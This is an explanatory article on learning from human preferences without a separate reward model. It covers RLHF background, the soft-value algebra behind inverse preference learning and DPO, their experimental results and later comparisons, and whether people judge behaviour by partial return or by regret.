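# Learning from human preferences without a separate reward model: fitting policies and Q-functions directly

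## What does it mean to learn from preferences without a reward model?

Preference learning trains an AI system on human comparisons. A person looks at two pieces of behaviour, such as two answers to the same question or two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. A training procedure uses many such choices to produce a policy, the rule by which the system acts. The usual procedure has two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model, a separate neural network that scores any piece of behaviour, so that its scores agree with the recorded choices. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates behaviour, the reward model scores it, and an update rule makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This two-stage procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by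 Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024, since revised), lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among its products.

A family of methods that took shape in 2023 learns from preferences without a separate reward model. These methods still use comparisons and a statistical assumption that links them to rewards. They use algebra from reinforcement learning to write the reward in terms of the policy, or of a Q-function (an estimate of how much reward will follow from an action), so the comparisons can train that policy or Q-function directly. The trained network still implies a reward, called the implicit reward, which can be computed from it.

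In mathematics and programming, developers now often train language models against a checker that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code on its tests. This also uses no learned reward model, as Wang and colleagues describe, but the reward is explicit from the start and people don't compare answers with each other. Preference methods are for cases where people can tell which answer is better but cannot write a test for it.

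### Fitting a reward, then optimising it

The deep-learning version of the two-stage method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without access to the game score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. One network fitted a reward to those judgements while a second network, the policy, learned to maximize that reward. As the policy improved, the contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

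To get from choices to numbers, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each item has a score and that the probability of preferring one item depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. For a clip, the score is the partial return, the sum of the rewards at each step within the clip. For a language model the score is usually a single number r(x,y) for a whole answer y to a prompt x. Fitting the reward model then amounts to ordinary classification. Training lowers the average of

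−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

over the dataset, where y_w is the answer that the person chose and y_l the one that the person rejected.

The formula uses only differences in reward, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's overall level. Adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. For whole answers this is harmless, because the bonus doesn't change which policy is best either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove both results in *Direct Preference Optimization* and use the freedom to choose this bonus.

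Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, and with 5,000 such choices the tuned model's continuations in a target style beat those of the untuned model 86% of the time in the eyes of human judges. Their second stage does not maximise the learned reward alone. It maximises

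E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

in which π_ref is the reference policy, the model from which training started, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the current policy generates. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, it keeps the text coherent, and it holds the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores mean something.

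The penalty needs tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports in an appendix that coefficients of 0 and 2 both led to poor human ratings and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Direct methods drop the reward model but still need this tuning, because they have their own β.

### Why people looked for a way round it

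The most obvious drawback of using a separate reward model is the hardware it requires. Most language-model work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage. PPO keeps four networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward. Wang and colleagues note that the policy must also generate new text at every gradient step. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) also count up to four separately trained networks in robotics, and they describe how errors cascade: a mistake in the reward model distorts the value estimates, which in turn distort the policy. The reward model also needs its own architecture, learning rate and stopping rule, and choosing the stopping rule well requires a validation set of comparisons labelled by people.

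*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with reinforcement learning itself. Policy gradients, which are updates estimated from a sample of outcomes, have high variance, and approximate dynamic programming, which learns value estimates from other value estimates, is unstable. According to the paper, researchers coped by simplifying the problem. Language-model work treated a whole answer as a single action with a single reward (a contextual bandit), and robotics work mostly used compact descriptions of the robot's state instead of camera images.

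Drift is another problem for reward models. A reward model learns from samples of the starting model's behaviour, and the outputs it has to score resemble those samples less as the policy moves away from the starting model. To address this, Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels during training and refitted the reward model 19 times. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a fixed set of labels 71% of the time. For the simpler style tasks, the new labels made no visible difference. A direct method that trains once on a fixed dataset has the same gap between its data and its eventual behaviour, so removing the reward model does not obviously solve the problem.

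Much of this criticism comes from researchers proposing a replacement, which is a reason for caution. The number of networks in the pipeline is easy to verify, but instability is harder to establish because it depends on who implements the method. On one simulated hopping task, Hejna and Sadigh's implementation of a standard two-stage baseline scored about 70, while an earlier paper had reported about 12 for the same baseline. They attribute the difference to careful tuning and data augmentation. Still, people continue to give simplicity and stability as the reasons for the direct route, for instance in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

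### States, actions and soft values

A Markov decision process describes a task that unfolds in steps. It consists of states s, actions a, a rule that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In text generation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the old text with that token appended, so transitions are not random. Work on language models usually leaves out discounting. If only finished answers are scored, every token except the last earns zero reward.

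The objective is to maximise the penalised return, which is the sum over steps of r(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). This is the same objective as before, written step by step. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty on the answer is exactly the sum of the penalties on its tokens.

The next definitions follow Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, who write τ where most preference papers write β. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s plus the best penalised return that can follow. It leaves out the penalty on a itself. The soft value of a state is

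V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β),

and the advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s). "Soft" refers to the way V combines the Q-values. When β is close to zero, V(s) is close to the largest Q-value among the actions that the reference policy ever takes. When β is very large, V(s) approaches the plain average of the Q-values under the reference policy. In between, it is a compromise that leans towards the good actions.

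The best policy now follows in a few lines. In state s the policy should maximise

Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))].

Take as a candidate

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

These numbers sum to one, because V(s) is exactly the constant that makes them do so. Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). Put this in place of Q(s,a) in the expression above, and the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

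V(s) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π* is the unique best policy, and V(s) is the penalised return that it achieves. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each action by the exponential of that action's advantage divided by β. The advantage therefore equals β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), so we can compute it directly from the two policies.

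Schulman and colleagues used these formulas to connect Q-learning with policy gradient methods. They showed that, under matching conditions, the gradient that trains a soft Q-function equals the gradient that trains a policy plus a term that fits the value estimate. This helps explain why preference methods can switch so freely between Q-functions and policies.

### Solving for the reward

Q-values at one step depend on values at the next. The soft Bellman equation states the dependence:

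Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where the expectation runs over possible next states. Ordinarily one knows the reward and wants Q, and because V(s′) itself depends on Q, finding it takes many rounds of updating. Going the other way takes a single subtraction:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)].

Take any table of numbers, treat it as a soft Q-function, and this equation returns the reward for which those numbers are correct. A Q-function therefore already contains a reward, and a second network to store the reward is redundant. For text, with deterministic transitions and no discounting, the expectation disappears; writing Q in terms of the policy then gives

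r(s,a) = V(s) − V(s′) + β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

The inversion also requires the next state. A language model's next state is known in advance, but for a robot the expectation over next states has to be estimated from recorded transitions. The algebra doesn't ensure that the recovered reward is sensible, so that has to come from the training data.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) turned this rearrangement into a learning method in *IQ-Learn*. They used demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert performing the task, rather than comparisons. The standard approach at the time searched for a reward under which the expert scored well and every other policy scored badly. It trained the reward and the policy against each other, which was hard to stabilise. Garg and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the map from Q-functions to rewards is one-to-one, and that the best policy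 for a given Q has a closed form (the exponential formula above, with a plain entropy bonus in place of a reference policy). They could therefore search over Q alone instead of over both a reward and a policy. On Atari games they reported scores three to seven times those of earlier imitation methods with a third of the environment steps, and on standard benchmarks the rewards they extracted from Q correlated strongly with the true ones.

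### What a policy leaves open

A Q-function pins down the reward at every step. A policy pins down less, because it reveals only the difference Q(s,a) − V(s) and says nothing about V(s) itself. The missing part has a well-known form, potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, and replace the reward r(s,a) by

r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

with Φ equal to zero once the task has ended. Every Q(s,a) then falls by Φ(s), and so does V(s). The advantages stay as they were, and so does the optimal policy. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, who credit the original result to Ng and co-authors in 1999, use shaping to say when two rewards for text generation count as equivalent. If Φ happens to be V, the shaped reward is exactly the advantage. So the optimal advantages are themselves a legitimate reward, with the same optimal policy as the reward that produced them.

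Whether shaping changes the predicted preference depends on what people compare. Over a stretch of behaviour, the added terms sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) because the intermediate potentials cancel. Two complete answers to the same prompt share their first state and both finish with a potential of zero, so shaping changes both totals by the same amount and leaves the Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. But two robot clips may start and end in different states, and shaping can then reverse which of them has the larger partial return.

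### A two-token example

In a toy example, a model writes answers of exactly two tokens, each either A or B. The reference policy chooses A or B with equal probability at each position, and β is 1. The reward comes with the final token and is 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA or BB.

We compute the values backwards from the last token. After a first token A, the two possible Q-values are 2 and 0, so V(after A) = log(½e² + ½e⁰) = 1.434. After a first token B, both Q-values are 1, so V(after B) = 1. The first token earns no reward, so its Q-values are the values of the states it leads to, 1.434 for A and 1 for B. That gives V(start) = log(½e^1.434 + ½e¹) = 1.240. The optimal policy starts with A with probability ½ exp(1.434 − 1.240) = 0.607.

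| Text so far | Next token | Reward | Q | V of text so far | Advantage | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 0 | 1.434 | 1.240 | 0.194 | 0.607 |
| (start) | B | 0 | 1.000 | 1.240 | −0.240 | 0.393 |
| A | A | 2 | 2.000 | 1.434 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| A | B | 0 | 0.000 | 1.434 | −1.434 | 0.119 |
| B | A | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| B | B | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

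Under the reference policy, the average final reward is 1 whether the first choice is A or B. The optimal policy favours A because it can then make AA more likely, although it incurs a penalty for departing from an even split. A larger β would increase that penalty and weaken the preference for A.

The inversion gives the opening A a reward of V(start) − V(after A) + log(0.607/0.5) = 1.240 − 1.434 + 0.194 = 0, as it should. For the final A in AA, it gives 1.434 − 0 + 0.566 = 2.

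Suppose we have only the two policies and add up the log-ratios along each answer. AA gets 0.194 + 0.566 = 0.760, and BA gets −0.240. The true rewards were 2 and 1. Each total is lower than the true reward by V(start) = 1.240, so the gap between the two answers is still 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers AA to BA is still 73%. But the log-ratios distribute reward differently across tokens. The opening A, which had no reward originally, now gets 0.194. We can't tell from comparisons between whole answers which distribution is right.

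### From demonstrations to comparisons

In May 2023, two years after IQ-Learn, Hejna and Sadigh applied it to preferences. Their method, inverse preference learning, puts the reward implied by a Q-function into the Bradley-Terry loss, and they tested it on simulated robots. The same month, Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization (DPO), which writes the reward of a whole answer in terms of a language model's own probabilities and fits those probabilities to the comparisons. The two projects were independent, though Hejna and Sadigh observe that their method reduces to DPO when the task has only one step. In October 2023 Hejna and colleagues extended direct policy training to tasks with many steps through contrastive preference learning, which makes a different assumption about what people judge when they compare behaviour. In April 2024 Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues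 derived DPO again token by token, treating the language model as a soft Q-function.

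## How does inverse preference learning fit a Q-function to comparisons?

Inverse preference learning (IPL) scores each step of a recorded segment by the reward that its Q-function implies, Q(s,a) − γV(s′), where s′ is the next state in the recording. The total for segment i is

Rᵢ = Σ_t [Q(s_t,a_t) − γV(s_{t+1})],

and the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is σ(R₁ − R₂). If the person chose segment 1, a gradient step raises Q for the actions in segment 1 and lowers it for the actions in segment 2. V stays fixed during this step.

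### The training loop

Hejna and Sadigh designed the method mainly for offline learning, in which the system trains on recordings and never acts. It uses a small dataset of segment pairs with people's choices and, where available, a larger dataset of transitions (s, a, s′) without rewards or labels. The policy that produced the recordings serves as the reference policy. Training repeats two updates:

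1. Update Q. Take a batch of comparisons and lower the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty on the implied rewards that a later paragraph explains.
2. Update V. Take states and actions from both datasets and move V(s) towards the soft value of the current Q-function.

A robot's actions are continuous, so the sum over actions in the definition of the soft value becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Extreme Q-learning (XQL), an existing algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, gets round this by minimising the average of

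e^z − z − 1, where z = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β,

over the recorded actions. The derivative with respect to V(s) is zero when the average of e^z equals 1, and rearranging that condition gives V(s) = β log E[exp(Q(s,a)/β)]. This is the soft value, with the recorded behaviour as the reference policy, and the update only ever needs sampled actions.

Most of the experiments instead use the value update from implicit Q-learning (IQL), because earlier preference work used it. IQL fits V to Q with a squared error weighted 0.7 where Q is above V and 0.3 where Q is below V. This makes V higher than the average Q-value of the recorded actions.

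Once Q and V have converged, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with each action weighted by exp(A(s,a)/β), where A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage. An action with an advantage of β gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of one with an advantage of zero. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the learned policy matches the optimal policy, π_ref(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β).

### Why the values must keep improving

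The one-to-one match between rewards and Q-functions holds only for a fixed policy π. To see why, write the rewards and the Q-values as vectors with one entry per state-action pair, and let P^π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one pair to the next when π chooses the actions. The inversion then reads

r = (I − γP^π)Q.

Because γ is below 1, the matrix I − γP^π has an inverse, and Q = r + γP^π r + γ²(P^π)² r + …, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. P^π depends on the policy, so the same Q-values imply different rewards under different policies.

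This matters because a Q-function can fit the comparisons perfectly and still produce a poor policy. In the two-token example, suppose the fitted reward is the true one but V is the value of the reference policy. V is then 1 after either opening, so both openings have a Q-value of 1. A policy extracted from these Q-values picks them equally often, whereas the best policy picks A 61% of the time. The extracted policy already favours a second A once it has written the first, so if we recompute V for this better policy, V after A rises to 1.434. Leaving the opening A's Q-value at 1 would now imply a reward of −0.434 for that token, so the next fit has to raise the Q-value to 1.434, which is the correct figure. The loop therefore alternates between updating V to account for better behaviour later on and updating Q to restore the agreement with the comparisons.

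### The convergence theorem

Hejna and Sadigh prove that this alternation converges to the optimal policy for the reward r* that minimises the comparison loss plus the penalty, under two conditions. This objective must be strictly convex in the reward, so that r* is its only minimiser, and the algorithm that supplies the value updates must converge to the optimal policy when the reward is fixed. The proof follows the argument of the example. Since r* is unique, every new fit of Q recovers the same reward under a better policy, and the Q-values can only rise until they reach those of the optimal policy.

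A two-stage method with the same loss and penalty would fit the same r*, so in theory both routes lead to the same policy. The proof covers tabular problems, where every state-action pair has its own adjustable number. With a squared penalty, the fit is then logistic regression with L2 regularisation, which is strictly convex as long as the penalty covers every state-action pair. The experiments instead use a neural network that shares parameters across states, penalise only pairs that occur in the recordings, and take single gradient steps rather than finishing each fit. IQL with a weight of 0.7 also estimates a value between the average and the best, so it doesn't strictly meet the first condition.

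### A shift that comparisons cannot detect

Add 0.1 to the reward of every step. Two segments of 64 steps each gain 6.4, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the predicted preference. The Q-values change a great deal, however, because each one adds up the bonus over all future steps. With γ = 0.99, that sum is

0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

*Reward Centering* (2024) gives the general rule: shifting every reward by c moves discounted values by c/(1 − γ).

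For IPL this is a serious problem. The comparison loss is equally low for infinitely many Q-functions at very different heights, so it cannot stop all the Q-values from drifting upwards together. Value updates based on policy improvement also push Q only upwards, and they stop when Q reaches its maximum for the current reward. If the implied reward keeps growing, that maximum keeps moving and training may never reach it. A two-stage method has the same ambiguity, but its reward stops changing before policy training begins. Many reward models also bound the reward directly by passing each step's output through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, as Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) note in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*.

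IPL fixes this by adding λ times the average squared implied reward to the loss. An average square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Shifting every reward by the same amount changes the mean but not the variance, so the penalty is lowest when the implied rewards average zero. The penalty also keeps the gaps between rewards finite. Without it, if the labels never contradict each other, widening every gap always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, so there is no best fit. Hejna and Sadigh mention smoothness as another benefit, since a Q-function can otherwise imply very different rewards for almost identical states.

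Centring the rewards on zero is a convention, and the comparisons provide no evidence for it. The choice doesn't affect which policy is best in a task that runs forever, but it may in a task that can end early. For example, a robot that receives a positive constant at each step gets more total reward by staying upright longer, while one that receives a negative constant gets more by falling over at once.

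### Results with human comparisons

The main test used human comparisons collected for a rival method, the Preference Transformer. Half of the tasks come from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour in simulated control, and involve a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The "medium-replay" data were recorded during the training of a mediocre policy, and the "medium-expert" data include expert behaviour. The other half come from Robomimic, in which a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can, and were recorded from human operators who were either proficient or of mixed skill. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons, of segments 50 or 100 steps long. Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with their own version of the standard pipeline, which trains a reward model and then runs IQL. Both methods used the same settings and data augmentation, and each was trained for a million steps with five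 random seeds. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations across seeds.

| Dataset | Reward model, then IQL | IPL | IPL without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 73.6 ± 6.7 | 10.4 ± 2.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 74.5 ± 10.1 | 52.8 ± 7.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 59.9 ± 5.1 | 4.9 ± 1.5 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 108.5 ± 0.6 | 58.8 ± 15.8 |
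| Lift, proficient operators | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 97.6 ± 2.9 | 85.2 ± 7.7 |
| Lift, mixed operators | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 87.2 ± 5.3 | 52.6 ± 10.1 |
| Can, proficient operators | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 74.8 ± 2.4 | 25.4 ± 5.3 |
| Can, mixed operators | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 57.6 ± 5.0 | 13.8 ± 5.7 |

The last column shows how much the method depends on the penalty. Without it, scores fell on all eight datasets, including from 73.6 to 10.4 on hopper medium-replay. Hejna and Sadigh think the Q-values probably exploded. The strength of the penalty mattered much less, although they used λ = 0.5 for locomotion and λ = 4 for Robomimic.

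The IPL paper describes the method as equal to or better than the baseline on six of the eight datasets, counting small deficits as ties. IPL has the higher mean on two, and its average over all eight is 79, compared with 84 for the baseline. Much of that gap comes from the hopper medium-expert dataset.

They also claim that IPL is more consistent, because its standard deviation averages 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the baseline. Their explanation is that IPL has no reward model whose errors the Q-function could amplify. But the difference comes entirely from hopper medium-replay, where the baseline's standard deviation was 35. Over the other seven datasets, the standard deviation averages 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the baseline.

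Replacing IQL with XQL, the version closest to the theory, raised the hopper medium-replay score to 80.4 but lowered the walker medium-expert score from 108.5 to 75.2.

### How many comparisons it needs

To vary the amount of data, Hejna and Sadigh used MetaWorld, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks, and replaced the human labeller with a script that always chose the segment with the higher true reward. The segments came from recordings that mixed noisy expert behaviour, behaviour meant for other tasks or other versions of the same task, and random actions. The reward-model baseline and IPL both trained only on the segments in the comparisons. Each cell gives the baseline's success rate in per cent, then IPL's.

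| Task | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 66.0 / 53.3 | 49.3 / 60.1 | 54.7 / 70.2 | 78.3 / 90.2 |
| Drawer Open | 65.9 / 62.1 | 87.2 / 78.7 | 89.7 / 89.5 | 94.6 / 96.6 |
| Sweep Into | 33.0 / 34.5 | 46.2 / 48.2 | 63.2 / 58.8 | 70.8 / 65.9 |
| Plate Slide | 54.6 / 52.9 | 57.2 / 55.8 | 23.9 / 55.4 | 55.2 / 54.9 |
| Assembly | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 5.5 |

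IPL has the higher mean in 11 of the table's 20 cells, but four of those are for Assembly, a task neither method learned. With 500 comparisons, the reward model was ahead on three of the five tasks. Many of the gaps are smaller than the spread between seeds. The results also assume ideal early stopping, since the table reports the highest point of each average learning curve.

IPL uses 278,537 parameters, a fifth fewer than the 348,426 used with an ordinary reward model. The Preference Transformer uses 2.9 million. The reduction matters more when memory is very tight. In a test with about 14,000 parameters per method, IPL's layers had 64 units and the baseline's had only 35, because the baseline also needed a reward network. With 500 comparisons, IPL's policy opened the drawer in 90% of attempts and the baseline's in 13%. On Button Press, the easiest task, the baseline did better at every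 data size.

### A reward that moves during training

In IPL, the implied reward and the policy change together, and Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge as a core limitation that this sometimes makes learning less stable. On the human comparisons, IPL's score often peaked well before the millionth training step and then declined. If they had stopped training at the peak on hopper medium-replay, IPL would have beaten the Preference Transformer's score of 84.5.

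Finding the peak, though, usually requires trying the policy out. The declining scores suggest that IPL needs a stopping rule for the policy, even though it doesn't need one for a reward model.

### Later tests

On D4RL, a score close to the baseline's on the hopper or the walker is weak evidence that IPL learned what people prefer. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that on many offline benchmarks, replacing every reward with zero or a constant works about as well as using the true rewards. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so when that behaviour is decent, the reward hardly matters. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore recommends training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control, but Hejna and Sadigh did not report one. The collapse without the penalty does show that a runaway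 Q-function ruins the policy even on these benchmarks.

Choi and colleagues built new MetaWorld datasets to avoid this weakness and ran IPL on eight tasks with six seeds and scripted labels. The plain reward-model baseline beat IPL on five of the eight. Averaged over the tasks, IPL succeeded in 24% of attempts with 500 comparisons and 30% with 1,000, while the baseline succeeded in 40% and 44%. The worst case for IPL was Drawer Open, where it succeeded in 19% of attempts with 500 comparisons and the baseline in 98%. Hejna and Sadigh, using different recordings, had found that the two methods performed almost equally on that task. IPL clearly outperformed the baseline at pressing a button from above, by 35% to 10%.

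Neither method came close to the 86% that IQL achieved with the true reward. Choi and colleagues' own method, which also fits an explicit reward but uses comparisons that place segments in ranked lists, reached 75% with 500 comparisons. They were proposing a competing method and may have tuned IPL less carefully than its inventors did. Still, their result agrees with *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which IPL "consistently lags behind" on eight MetaWorld tasks, averaging 24% success with 100 comparisons and 29% with 200.

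More recent work on robots still uses explicit rewards. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with only ten labelled pairs. They use a pretrained video model to match unlabelled segments with labelled ones, infer thousands more labels from the matches, and fit a reward function to all the labels. In principle, the inferred labels could instead train a Q-function through IPL's loss.

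The most favourable later evidence comes from teams of agents. In *O-MAPL*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) apply the same substitution to cooperative tasks, mainly battles in StarCraft II. They give each agent its own Q-function and value function and combine these into team values by a weighted sum. The combination has to be linear to keep the comparison objective concave in the Q-values, and they prove that a two-layer combining network would lose this property. On all 19 StarCraft scenarios, their method had a higher average win rate than a two-stage baseline with a reward model. In one 20-against-20 battle, it won 25% of games and the baseline won 6%.

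Running IPL separately for each agent did worse than the two-stage baseline on 14 of the 19 scenarios when the labels came from a rule. Adding up the agents' values with equal weights beat the baseline on 18, so most of the improvement came from treating the agents as a team. Bui and colleagues took the labels either from the known quality of the recordings or from GPT-4o, which read descriptions of the game states, so no people labelled the data for these experiments.

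## Do people compare behaviour by its reward or by how close it is to optimal?

Inverse preference learning, like most work since Christiano and colleagues, assumes that people compare segments by their partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) disputes this and proposes that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available.

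### Equal rewards, unequal regrets

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In two recordings, it starts five steps from the goal and takes two steps, towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. Both recordings have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between them, but most people would surely pick the one in which the robot approaches the goal.

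The regret of a segment is

Σ_t [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t,a_t)],

where V\* and Q\* are the best achievable returns without any penalty for departing from a reference policy. Without that penalty, the best action in a state has an advantage of exactly zero, and every worse action adds to the regret. When transitions are not random, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(first state) − [partial return + V\*(last state)].

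From five steps away, the best possible return is −5. The approaching robot collects −2 and ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other robot also collects −2 but ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model puts the negated regrets into the Bradley-Terry formula and predicts that 98% of people will choose the approaching robot.

The two models can also rank a pair of segments in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one segment in which a car speeds towards a wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car loses reward during its segment, so the partial-return model ranks the first segment higher.

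When outcomes are random, regret depends only on the decision. If buying a lottery ticket is a bad bet, buying a winning ticket has as much regret as buying a losing one.

Regret also removes the ambiguity that potential-based shaping creates for partial returns, because shaping leaves advantages unchanged and all shaped versions of a reward therefore give the same regrets. For two complete answers to the same prompt, the regret and partial-return models make identical predictions, because both answers start from the same state and no further reward follows either.

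### The delivery experiment

To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The workers learned the rewards as amounts of money: 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, −1 for an ordinary move, and small adjustments for coins, roadblocks and brick surfaces. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring, at some point, hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

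Because the researchers knew the reward, they could compute both scores for every segment and check which predicted the choices better. They also fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. The weights in the table are scaled so that the partial return has a weight of 1. The loss is the average negative log probability given to the actual choice, on comparisons held out from fitting.

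| Model | First state | Partial return | Last state | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | – | – | – | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Weights fitted to the choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither model predicted them well. Regret's loss of 0.573 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for partial return. The fitted weights show that people cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about what it earned on the way, and that they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as regret requires.

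The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the models disagree, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary recordings. But they also collected an extra batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, which without that batch had learned policies worse than random driving. With the full data, reward functions under either model produced near-optimal driving whenever they were fitted to about 180 comparisons or more, while the regret model succeeded more often with about 90 or fewer.

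### What the choices reveal about the reward

Knox and colleagues also prove that if people followed the regret model, unlimited comparisons would be enough to recover a reward with the right optimal policies. Only segments made entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, so they rank above all others and show which actions are optimal in each state.

Partial return offers no such guarantee. As in inverse preference learning, adding a constant to every reward has no detectable effect on preferences, but it can change the best policy in a task that can end early. One-step segments also contain no information about the discount factor.

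A third failure involves gambles. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one either loses 10 or wins a prize, with equal probability. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. A rater who always picks the larger partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the better action can't be inferred from the labels. A rater who follows regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a recording where it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9. This failure occurs only if raters never make mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the prize can be inferred from how often they make them.

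These proofs describe what ideal labels would contain. They give a reason to want people to judge by regret, but they are separate from the evidence that people do so.

### What a rater has to know

To judge by regret, a rater has to recognise optimal behaviour, which is easy when a robot walks away from its goal and hard when the rater knows little about the task. Knox and colleagues made the best route difficult to work out from most squares of their grid, and regret still predicted choices better than partial return. But their participants had learned the exact rewards and practised driving the van, and people who label data for a real system may not have prepared in this way.

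Raters may also imagine a less capable agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road has less regret if the car drives perfectly. But if the trained car swerves, a rater's preference for the cliff road can lead it to drive off the cliff. They therefore replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the rater believes the agent will follow. In their human study, simple interventions that changed participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities had a statistically significant effect on their choices. In simulations, labels that assumed an optimal agent often led to worse policies than labels based on a more realistic belief. So even where people do judge by regret, it may be better for them to judge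 by what the trained agent will be able to do.

Other proposals require less of the rater. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy score a segment by its partial return plus the reward the rater expects from its last state onward. They show that an agent can still infer the rater's goals from such choices, whatever the rater believes about the future. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula. The formula gives the first state a weight of 0 and regret gives it −1, so the −0.53 from the delivery experiment lies about halfway between them. *SP3O* (2026) also proposes a compromise between partial return and regret, in which raters only need to understand where the policy they are evaluating tends to lead.

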